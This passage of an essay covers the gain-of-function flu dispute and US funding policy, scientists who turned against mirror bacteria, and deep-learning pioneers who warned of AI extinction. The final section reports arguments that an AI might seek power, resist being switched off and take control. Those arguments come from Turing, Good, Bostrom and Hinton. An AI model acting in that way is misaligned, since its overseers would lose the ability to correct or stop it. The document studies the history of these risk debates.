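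Supporters of the experiments also claimed they would help develop vaccines. Lipsitch and Galvani replied that developers had made many vaccines without understanding in detail how the virus spreads. A laboratory can also explore only a few of the ways a virus might become contagious, so a vaccine matched to a laboratory-made virus might not match the one that eventually emerged.

Kawaoka disputed this, telling Undark that the work had already shown that countries should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine. This is the defenders' best point, because before 2011 scientists did not know whether H5N1 could spread between mammals at all, and a government deciding how much to spend on an H5N1 vaccine would want to know. Lipsitch and Galvani conceded that a full understanding of transmission would eventually require work with whole viruses, though they preferred to use seasonal strains to which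 people already have some immunity. But by 2014 the two groups had answered the basic question, so scientists had to justify further experiments of the same kind by what they would add, which was much less.

Vincent Racaniello, a virologist at Columbia University, defended the research on different grounds. He said on a podcast in July 2014 that nobody should tell scientists what to work on, because nobody knows where the next good result will come from. That is a reasonable argument for funding basic research in general, but it does not favour the dangerous experiments over safer ones, which can also produce unexpected results.

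### Two statements in one month

Three safety lapses badly damaged trust in laboratory containment in the summer of 2014. In June, a lapse at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax. On 1 July, workers found six vials of smallpox virus in an unsecured storage room on the NIH campus. Soon afterwards, the public learned that the CDC had accidentally shipped out H5N1. The lapses happened at some of the country's leading institutions, though none involved a virus that anyone had made more contagious.

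Lipsitch was already planning a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, when the NIH emailed the longest-serving members of the NSABB to say their terms were over. Four of them, including Imperiale, joined Lipsitch's group, and reporters telephoned during the meeting to ask what had happened. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist and another of the four, told Undark that a "huge luck element" had drawn attention to the meeting.

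Some participants wanted a moratorium, while others thought that would be hostile to experimental science. In its statement of 14 July, the Cambridge Working Group (2014) called for researchers to curtail the creation of "potential pandemic pathogens" until there had been a "quantitative, objective and credible assessment" of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives. The group suggested a modern version of Asilomar as a starting point. It also warned that incidents with regulated pathogens were occurring more than twice a week in American laboratories, but did not say how many were serious.

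Most of the 18 founders were laboratory scientists and epidemiologists, according to CIDRAP's *Experts call for risk-benefit talks on lab-modified pathogens*. CIDRAP's publisher, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, was one of the founders. Inglesby, Simonsen and Richard Roberts, a molecular biologist and Nobel laureate, signed. A few founders were outsiders, including a bioethicist, a specialist in public law and a member of Third World Network, an advocacy group. Hundreds of people later added their names.

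The reply appeared two weeks later. Racaniello and two other virologists, Paul Duprex and Sean Whelan, had drafted it with help from Kawaoka, and 36 scientists signed it, including Kawaoka and Fouchier. CIDRAP's *Scientists voice support for research on dangerous pathogens* quotes Duprex saying they could either "keep our heads down" or explain why their research mattered. He acknowledged that the Cambridge statement was one of their reasons for acting.

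The group, which called itself Scientists for Science, said in a statement that it was confident researchers could study dangerous pathogens safely. It argued that well-run laboratories with trained staff gave better protection than limits on experiments. It rejected the comparison with Asilomar because biologists in 1975 had almost no rules to follow, whereas safety committees and funding agencies now examined research plans in advance. It also argued that risks and benefits were hard to weigh accurately because useful results often arrived unexpectedly and over many years.

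The point about regulation was fair, but it showed only that somebody had reviewed the experiments. Lipsitch and Galvani noted that US rules required a risk–benefit analysis for this kind of flu research, and that nobody had published one, if anyone had done one. If the benefits are too unpredictable to weigh, it is hard to see how a committee could know that they justify a small chance of a pandemic. Virologists had a strong personal reason to take safety seriously, because they would probably be the first people infected. That helps to explain their confidence, but it does not settle how much risk they were entitled to impose on everyone else.

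The language on both sides made the groups seem further apart than they were. One of Racaniello's podcast colleagues wondered whether the Cambridge group was "McCarthy-like". But neither statement called for a permanent ban, and both proposed that the scientific community discuss the risks with people who could assess them. They differed mainly over whether the riskiest experiments should stop in the meantime. Scientists for Science also defended research on dangerous pathogens in general and never mentioned gain-of-function studies by name. Someone who valued that research but wanted stricter rules for a small part of it could therefore consistently sign both statements.

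Ian Lipkin, an infectious disease researcher at Columbia, took roughly this position. He had signed the European letter in December 2013, explaining that he wanted guidelines for gain-of-function work and did not want to shut it all down. He also signed the Scientists for Science statement within days of its release.

Other scientists in related fields went further than the Cambridge group. Steven Salzberg, a computational biologist who had helped sequence flu genomes, called for a permanent ban in a comment to the government, collected in NIH (2014). He wrote that the benefits were "minimal if not zero".

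Microbiologists and infectious disease researchers signed both statements, but the two scientists whose experiments began the dispute helped to lead the defence, while none of the Cambridge founders did that kind of experiment. The founders had expertise in epidemiology, microbiology and biosecurity, the fields needed to judge how an escaped virus might spread. They also had little to lose from a halt except the goodwill of some colleagues. Their warnings are therefore a weaker exception to insider optimism than Berg's decision to stop his own experiment. The builders' moratorium of 2012 is also a weak exception, because they never said they had come to share the worry.

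### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies on influenza and certain coronaviruses while it assessed the risks and benefits. This was close to what the Cambridge group had requested three months earlier. But critics had made similar arguments since 2012 with much less effect, so the accidents of that summer probably mattered at least as much as the group's statement.

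The pause also stopped research that the critics had not objected to. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University, who had signed the Scientists for Science statement, had to suspend all his laboratory work on seasonal flu. Christopher Brooke at the University of Illinois lost a few months of work on a strain he considered low-risk. Virologists had predicted, largely correctly, that officials would be unable to separate the dangerous experiments from related ones.

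The government lifted the pause in 2017 and replaced it with a review framework called P3CO. An anonymous committee in the Department of Health and Human Services now decided whether proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens could receive funding. Undark describes one team that applied in February 2022 to study mutations in a weakened version of the Covid-19 virus. The researchers corresponded with officials for more than a year. In July 2024 they learned that the committee had turned them down, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Imperiale, who had signed the Cambridge statement, thought the process was far too slow.

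By then Covid-19 had made the subject partisan. Some scientists suspected that the pandemic had begun with an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which had used NIH funds for coronavirus research, while others thought the evidence pointed to infected animals. In May 2024 the Biden administration announced broader rules. They would have increased the number of studies needing special review but were narrower than an earlier proposal, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus, and that scientists who had warned against impeding useful research were also largely optimistic.

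On 5 May 2025, the day before the new rules were due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order calling for their replacement. In response, NIH (2025) ended support for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it everywhere else. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts called its wording vague. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), on the Chinese site Huxiu, puts the number of suspended projects at 40. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

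Under the permanent policy of 20 July 2026, the United States Government (2026) will no longer fund research that meets two conditions. First, the research must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or changing which species it can infect. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". The ferret experiments of 2011 would almost certainly meet both conditions, as would the creation of mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules.

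Research that might meet the definition can still receive money if an independent board first concludes that it does not meet it. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who don't can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy covers only federally funded research, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop the rest.

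The second condition is important because many harmless experiments change a microbe's host range or drug resistance. The policy defines the consequences broadly, including a surge in hospital admissions or a loss of agricultural trade, and researchers make the first judgement about their own work. In an article summarised in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch said that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who had welcomed parts of the 2024 rules, thought the new ones were meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

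The American Society for Microbiology also objected, saying the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks (ASM, 2026). ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* for investment in safer facilities and training instead. Scientists for Science had taken essentially the same position twelve years earlier, when the virologists had far more influence.

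The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* argues that virologists lost because the question had always been political, and specialists could not settle it among themselves. Its argument about who should decide is persuasive, since the risk fell on the public. It is less clear that the critics won, because the Cambridge group had wanted a careful quantitative comparison of particular experiments with safer ones, but the government has instead adopted a broad prohibition whose limits even Lipsitch finds uncertain.

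Officials have not yet clarified this. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. The shorter period ended on 17 November 2026. A week later, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes still showed no guidance from the NIH. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the projects that the agency flagged in 2025 suspended until the guidance is issued.

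## Biologists who gave up mirror bacteria

Nobody has made a mirror organism. Several of the scientists best placed to try had already given up the idea and begun warning others against it before the American policy of July 2026. The fullest account of how they changed their minds is journalist Stephen Ornes's (2026) MIT Technology Review article, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. The scientists' own writing supports its main points.

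### Why reversed molecules could be dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that, like left and right gloves, are mirror images of each other and not interchangeable. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things mostly use only one form. Cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids, while their DNA and RNA are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these would be reversed. Its parts would still fit one another, so it could work as well as an ordinary bacterium, but they would not fit the molecules that other organisms use to find and kill bacteria.

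An animal's first defence against bacteria is immune cells with receptors that bind to particular bacterial molecules. Nearly all of these molecules are handed, so the receptors might miss the reversed versions. Later defences could also fail. To make antibodies against a new bacterium, the body usually has to cut up its proteins and show the pieces to other immune cells, but the body's enzymes are bad at cutting mirror proteins. McCarty and Moorhouse, in *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, describe an experiment in which mice injected with ordinary proteins made antibodies, but mice injected with the mirror versions made none that could be detected.

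A few people are born without a working system for displaying those protein pieces. They suffer constant infections, and few live past the age of ten, even with preventive antibiotics. Their illness suggests what a mirror infection might be like, but the comparison is imperfect because ordinary germs can feed on these patients easily, and a mirror bacterium might find that harder.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill huge numbers of bacteria. The chemist and Nobel laureate Jack Szostak says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that he is "absolutely 100 percent sure" mirror bacteria would resist normal phages. Many of the single-celled predators that eat bacteria might also fail to recognise them. A mirror bacterium could not use much of the food around it, because most natural sugars have the wrong handedness, but some nutrients have no handedness. Even if it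 grew slowly, it could spread if almost nothing killed it. With unlimited food, one cell whose descendants increased by 10% a day would have about 10<sup>30</sup> descendants after two years, roughly the number of bacteria on Earth, though real food supplies would run out long before that.

### A popular idea in 2019

The first recorded warning came in 1992, soon after biologists in California made a large mirror-image protein. In response, the Purdue University chemists James Brewster and Michael Laskowski wrote that escaped mirror life would have "a built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life". They advised anyone hoping to make mirror life to consider this before starting, and to expect trouble from the public, politicians and other scientists. In 2010 the magazine *Wired* told a general audience that a photosynthetic mirror microbe could destroy life as we know it.

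Synthetic biologists, who redesign living things or try to build them from scratch, gave the warning little attention. David Relman, a microbiologist and infectious disease specialist at Stanford, told Ornes that twenty years ago the argument was almost purely theoretical. That is a fair excuse for not acting on the warning, but a weaker one for not investigating it once people began planning to build mirror bacteria.

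In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists spent four days in Northern Virginia suggesting ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria became one of their favourites. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California. They hoped to learn about the origin of life and to use the bacteria to make a new kind of drug, which appealed partly because the immune system would be less likely to react to it. A weaker immune reaction could also make a mirror bacterium deadly, but nobody at the meeting seems to have pursued that possibility.

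Glass blames this partly on who attended. "There was not an immunologist or an infectious disease person in the room," he said. He came closest, because he worked with bacteria and viruses that cause disease, but he did not study how they cause it. He also thinks the specialists misjudged how near the technology was. The chemists making ever larger mirror molecules and the biologists trying to build ordinary cells from scratch did not know how much progress the other group had made.

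The National Science Foundation then gave a team that included Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, a grant to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". McCarty and Moorhouse put the award at $3 million, while *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, put it at $4 million. Funding bodies in China and Germany also paid for work on mirror biology. The American team had thought about safety, as the word "safely" shows, but evidently had not considered that it might be unachievable.

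### An inquiry from a neighbouring field

Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation linked to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. Someone in its biosecurity group, whom Ornes does not name, suggested looking into mirror organisms. In 2019 Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity questions, including those about mirror organisms.

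Esvelt had already warned the public about an invention of his own. About half of an animal's offspring inherit an ordinary gene, but nearly all of them inherit a gene drive, so a change made in a few animals can spread through a whole wild population. In 2013 Esvelt helped pioneer a way to make gene drives with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. One possible use was to make mosquitoes hostile to the malaria parasite. Almost immediately he argued that nobody should use the method for profit until it had proper safeguards and had been shown to work against malaria. In 2016 he asked in MIT Technology Review whether a scientist has "the right to run an experiment" that could affect the whole world if it went wrong.

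Esvelt's gene-drive warning is a clearer example of a builder speaking early than anything in the story of mirror bacteria, because he had just helped create the method and his advice would have delayed any income from it. He continued the work, though, and Ornes reports that his group now develops gene drives designed to stay in one area.

Esvelt worked in a field adjacent to mirror bacteria research. He read about immunity, predators and the growth of microbes, and came to suspect that mirror bacteria could cause unstoppable infections if they escaped. He also thought someone could turn them into a weapon. He knew he was not an expert in all the relevant fields, so he began calling people who were. In February 2022 he explained his reasoning to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something.

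Relman could not reassure him. Back in California, he presented the argument to leading immunologists, ecologists and microbiologists, again hoping that one of them would find a flaw, but none did. "Something about it was new to every person," he told Ornes. Each expert knew part of the subject, but evidently none had put the parts together.

### Trying to refute it

Relman and Szostak then gathered a larger group, which included Adamala. Through late 2023 and early 2024, they asked specialists to challenge the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's survival. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first. He reasoned that the immune system can make antibodies against any shape, so "who cares if it's a mirror?" He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies, because an immune system that doesn't detect an infection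 may never make them.

Glass changed his mind in early 2024, after Relman and James Wagstaff, a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, visited him to go through the arguments. He said the conversation made him feel ill. He realised that his past twenty years of work "could be setting the world up for this incredible catastrophe", even though the cells he had been building were not mirror cells.

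Adamala also came to believe that the risk was real, and could not understand how she had missed it. "I wasn't even the one that brought up the risks first," she said, adding that she was embarrassed to admit it. She and the other builders learned of the danger from others. Chemists in adjacent fields had pointed it out in 1992, and a funder's biosecurity staff and a biologist from another specialty had later revived the argument. The builders were unusual because they examined an argument that threatened their own project, accepted it, and then helped make the case in public.

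The group deserves some credit for clearly inviting sceptics to find a mistake. But it tested the claim mostly through discussion, and failing to refute a prediction is weaker evidence than a successful experiment. Open Philanthropy was also involved from the start, and an organisation that looks for catastrophic risks is more likely than most to find one persuasive. Its involvement matters less for people like Hand and Glass, who began as doubters, and Glass's career had given him many reasons to remain one.

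In the second half of 2024 the scientists wrote up their findings and briefed officials, including some at the White House, the National Security Agency, the United Nations and the British government. They went public in December with an article in *Science*, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), and a separate 299-page technical report. The article's 38 authors came from ten countries and included Thomas Inglesby, an early critic of the H5N1 experiments.

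The article reports that most of its authors had been sceptical at first, and that making mirror bacteria had been a long-term goal for some. Glass and Adamala gave Ornes similar accounts. Two of the authors later wrote in Think Global Health that the article was a warning against a technology that some of the group had spent years working towards.

### What the scientists asked for

Adamala and colleagues could not rule out a mirror bacterium spreading through many ecosystems and lethally infecting "a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans". They did not predict this or say that all life would end, so their claim was more cautious than many of the headlines about it. McCarty and Moorhouse note that "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the technical report. They think it unlikely that every animal species would die out, because some might happen to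 recognise mirror bacteria or live somewhere too cold for them.

Adamala and colleagues were much firmer in their recommendation than in their prediction. They wrote that nobody should create mirror life, and funders should refuse to pay for the attempt, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They rejected Asilomar's solution of using weakened bacteria because mirror bacteria might evolve around the weakness, and once one laboratory had made a weakened strain, others could remove the safeguards fairly easily. Glass also expected commercial pressure. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, he imagines a drug company promising to contain its mirror life and asking everyone to trust it.

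Adamala and colleagues thought countermeasures could protect only part of what was at risk. Some antibiotics would probably still work, and scientists might develop mirror phages to attack the bacteria, but nobody could treat every forest and ocean.

The biologists gave up less than this may suggest. No mirror bacterium existed, so nobody had to stop an experiment that was about to succeed, as Janet Mertz did in 1971. No company was selling one either. Adamala and colleagues wanted research on mirror molecules and most work on synthetic cells to continue without new restrictions, so the scientists could stay in their fields. The effect on the whole profession was harder to predict. A Stanford co-author described a concern that the report could add to public fear of biotechnology (Stanford University, 2024).

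### The case against the alarm

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is too early for a broad moratorium, which could hold up research with medical benefits. The two sides nearly agree on the state of the technology. Adamala and colleagues wrote that mirror life was probably at least a decade away. The University of Utah, where the co-author and former enthusiast Michael Kay works, describes even the simplest mirror bacterium as far too complex to attempt now.

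If mirror life is so distant, a ban on creating it sacrifices almost nothing today, and Zhu's objection to the ban is much weaker. His objection is stronger against restrictions on related research, which already has uses. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the article, replies that the discussion cannot wait until mirror life is close, because by then scientists will already have done the disputed work.

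Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would be dangerous. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he argues that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. He later told Ornes that among possible harms to humanity, this one was "about position 382 on my list". Adamala and colleagues had already conceded that mirror bacteria would be worse at finding food, but argued that being hard to kill might make up for it. Which effect would be larger depends on the species and the environment, and nobody can measure it directly without making mirror bacteria.

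Other objections are easier to test. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, says in BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He adds that some common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and he expects drug-resistant germs to be a greater threat. Other critics note that certain sugars already exist in both forms, even on germs, and that the immune system can recognise both. The findings on short chains make it risky to generalise from a few mirror proteins to a whole bacterium. They do not contradict the mouse experiment that McCarty and Moorhouse describe, since different molecules may provoke different responses.

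Perrin's point about antibiotics is sound for hospital patients but has little bearing on crops and wild animals. It may be too hopeful even for people, because antibiotics often fail to prevent infections in patients whose immune systems do not work, and everyone's immune system might fail against a mirror bacterium.

Esvelt says that nobody has seriously tried to show that mirror life could not wipe out everything. He wants the work paused, perhaps indefinitely, because he thinks no economic benefit could justify risking the future of humanity. This argument is strong if the danger is reasonably plausible. But it would forbid a great many things if it applied whenever nobody could rule out a disaster, so the evidence about immunity and ecology still matters.

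In September 2025, the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of the *Science* authors had founded. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), speakers held a variety of views on the threat from mirror bacteria, and one said that significant evidence for assessing it was lacking. Speakers suggested testing how animals or laboratory-grown tissues respond to mirror molecules, which would not require a mirror bacterium. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such research.

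### Where to draw the line

The most practical disagreement is over whether to make a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins. Nobody has made one. Adamala and others want researchers not to, because they think it would bring a self-replicating mirror organism much closer. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce useful medicines more efficiently than chemistry can. He thinks a tool for making molecules is still far from a living thing.

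The 2024 article set a less restrictive limit. It recommended preventing anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins, but did not single out the ribosome. Some of the people who signed it now want to stop earlier. Oehm argues for a wide margin because a limit set just short of disaster leaves the world in danger if anyone slightly exceeds it. He co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, and a limit at the ribosome might leave that work largely unaffected. Zhu's laboratory has more reason to want a later limit. Neither man's interest is evidence of how large the gap is.

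Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept them if scientists never put one into a cell. Even Ellington, who ranks the danger very low, told the 2025 workshop that creating a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

### The response so far

UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large philanthropic funders have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board warned in its brief *Mirror Life* that progress on mirror molecules could make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, allowing more people to attempt it. The board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible.

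As of July 2026, BBC Science Focus knew of no group working to create a mirror organism. Proposals for binding rules, including a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention and legal limits on the mirror DNA that companies may sell, were still under discussion. Restraint therefore depends mostly on funders and on scientists' own choices, and a private laboratory with its own money could ignore both.

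In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (November 2026), Nield reported a possible way to detect mirror life. Adamala and colleagues had asked for such methods in case prevention failed, but detecting a mirror bacterium in the wild would not provide a way to remove it.

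## Deep-learning pioneers who warned of extinction

The synthetic biologists who gave up mirror bacteria first heard about the danger from people outside their specialty. The most famous AI researchers to warn of extinction did too, although the argument took far longer to reach them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who went public in 2023, had spent decades on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. They were warning about deep learning, which they had helped to build. It uses large neural networks and is the basis of ChatGPT and its rivals.

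By then the basic argument was more than seventy years old. It began with people who worked on the first computers.

### Three warnings from early computing

Alan Turing, whose theory of computation underlies the modern computer, discussed the danger of thinking machines in two BBC radio talks in 1951. In one he said that a machine able to think might think better than people do, a prospect he called "remote but not astronomically remote". In the other he predicted that thinking machines would soon surpass human abilities, because they would not die and could become smarter by talking to one another. He said people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage.

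Scholars disagree about how seriously Turing meant this. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, considers it gentle mockery of people who feared machines, though with a serious edge. Turing proposed no precautions. He referred his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, for the idea of machines taking control. An outsider had therefore raised the idea before him, as H. G. Wells had with the atomic bomb.

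The mathematician Norbert Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns led him to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. According to Bynum, in *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, he began to write and lecture about its social effects soon after the war. He later explained that he had decided to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" (quoted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017).

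In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) pointed to checkers programs that learned from the games they played and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours. He argued that when a machine learns, its designer loses track of many of the steps by which it reaches a decision. He also argued that machines act so much faster than people that the designer may notice a mistake too late to prevent a disaster, so people need to be sure in advance that the purpose they give a machine is the one they want. Wiener imagined a machine that learned to run a "push-button war" by playing war games. If the rules for winning differed from what the country needed, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

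Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, was less worried by it than the mathematician, who worked in a neighbouring field. Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmer's intentions.

The third warning came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing. The IEEE Computer Society lists him among the seven people who helped design the second version of Colossus, an early electronic computer. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, one of the first neural networks. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good predicted that the first machine to far surpass human intelligence would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

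Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first machine to surpass people in this way would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

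People who quote this passage often leave out the proviso and the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. He was recommending the project as well as warning about it. In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), he suggested founding an association to deal with the dangers. In a 1998 biographical note for an award, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop machines from taking over. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, reports that nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony and that probably only Good's assistant knew it existed. This warning therefore had almost no audience until Barrat's book came out in 2013, four years after Good's death.

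Turing, Wiener and Good knew as much about computers as almost anyone at the time. But none of them was close to building the machine he described, so they had no project to give up. Turing estimated that the danger would arrive within the next thousand years.

### The argument leaves the field and comes back

After 2000, the people who did most to develop the argument worked outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, co-founded an institute in 2000 to hasten the arrival of AI smarter than humans. Within a few years he decided that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless its makers first worked out how to give it the right goals. In 2002 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity might die out. He expanded the argument into a book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. Brundage (2015) reviewed it and found it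 clearer and more rigorous than any earlier work on the subject.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom explained more fully why an AI might harm people without being hostile to them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computers and influence, and harder to reach after someone has switched the machine off. An AI with an apparently harmless goal might therefore acquire power and resist interference. This argument does not depend on how the AI works, so people with little experience of building AI could make it but could not use it to predict when the danger would arrive.

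Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-written the standard AI textbook, brought the argument back into the field. He was not one of the pioneers of deep learning. In 2014 he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote a newspaper article about the danger. Five years later he made the case in his book *Human Compatible*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl wrote in an endorsement that the book had converted him, and that Russell was a leading authority "unlike outside alarmists and futurists". Much of Russell's case resembled what Wiener and Bostrom had already written, so Pearl's comment suggests that some researchers needed to hear it from a fellow AI researcher.

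### Bengio reads the argument and carries on

Bengio endorsed Russell's book too. He praised it for addressing the problem of machines that do what people ask but not what they intend, which he called "a fundamental challenge for humanity". He then continued working to make neural networks more capable.

He explains why in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of the book and understood the argument intellectually, but had not absorbed what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and that society would gain a lot from weaker systems first. He also thought AI that far off would probably work quite differently from existing systems, which made safeguards hard to design. He was glad other people studied safety.

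When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language. GPT-4, released the following March, was better at reasoning, although he thought OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and training data. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

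Bengio's own research gave him another reason to worry. For over two years he had been working on a new training method that might give neural networks the deliberate reasoning he thought they lacked. If networks like ChatGPT could already do so much without this method, and the method might supply some of what was missing, human-level AI could be close. This part of his warning owed the most to his being an insider, because only someone working on the remaining problems could judge how many were left.

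In early 2023, Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He had encountered the argument about control four years earlier but carried on as before. It began to affect what he did only when he thought such a machine might arrive in his lifetime or his grandchild's. He did not claim that the shorter forecast itself made the machine dangerous.

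Bengio writes that researchers find it painful to think their work may be destructive, so they tend to brush the idea aside or look for reassuring arguments. He accepts that his new opinions may also be biased. He quotes Leo Szilard on his 1939 quarrel with Enrico Fermi over what it meant to be conservative about a chain reaction, and sides with Szilard on policy. He argues that scientists should avoid claims they cannot support, but that people making decisions should take precautions before they are certain. Bengio also disowns a quotation that became attached to his change of mind. Fortune reported that he told the BBC, "You could say I feel lost", but he writes that he never said he felt lost to the BBC or anyone else.

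### Hinton and copies that share what they learn

Hinton began working on neural networks as a graduate student in 1972 and long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. Two days after his departure from Google became news in May 2023, he explained to a conference why he had changed his mind, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He said that models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain but knew perhaps a thousand times as much as any one person.

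Part of the explanation was that digital systems can share what they learn. Engineers can train identical copies of a network on different material, using a different computer for each copy. They then combine the resulting changes to the network's connections and apply them to every copy, so all the copies benefit from material that only one has seen. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections, so one person has to explain things to another.

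Bengio, who credits Hinton with this argument, puts the speed of human speech at 39 bits per second. If a network stores the strengths of a trillion connections as 16-bit numbers, reciting them all at that speed would take about 13,000 years, whereas computers can exchange them fast enough to do so repeatedly during training. A digital network also survives the loss of its hardware, because engineers can load the same numbers onto another machine. Turing had named both advantages in 1951, when he said that machines would not die and could learn from one another, but Hinton could point to working systems that had them.

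These advantages help explain how AI could come to know more than people. They are weaker evidence that it would have better judgement, since much of what the copies learn comes from human writing. They also do not show that it would be dangerous. Hinton's argument for that was that an AI allowed to choose its own subgoals would soon find that gaining control helps with almost everything else. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been saying this for years. Hinton added a technical reason to expect digital intelligence to overtake human intelligence, along with a shorter forecast. According to *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), he had recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less.

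Hinton said he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He also cited his age, 75. He did not accuse the company of anything and called it a "proper steward" of the technology. He had already voiced some concern while at Google, telling CBS in March that people needed to think hard about how to control AI. He risked less than a younger researcher would have, because he was near the end of his career and Google had bought his company for $44 million in 2013. But he did have to say in public that he regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it.

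He had no remedy to propose. He told the conference that it might be rational to stop developing AI, but that it was naive to expect this while companies and countries were competing.

### The extinction statement of May 2023

In March 2023 an open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Bengio signed it and Hinton did not, although Hinton also thought that companies should not build larger systems until they understood whether they could control them.

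On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

The statement gave no probability and asked for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could sign it. It is good evidence that many leading AI builders took the risk of extinction seriously, but it does not show how likely they thought extinction was. Company heads may also have hoped to look responsible while continuing to compete. That suspicion applies less to Hinton, who had just left Google, and Bengio, who was a university professor.

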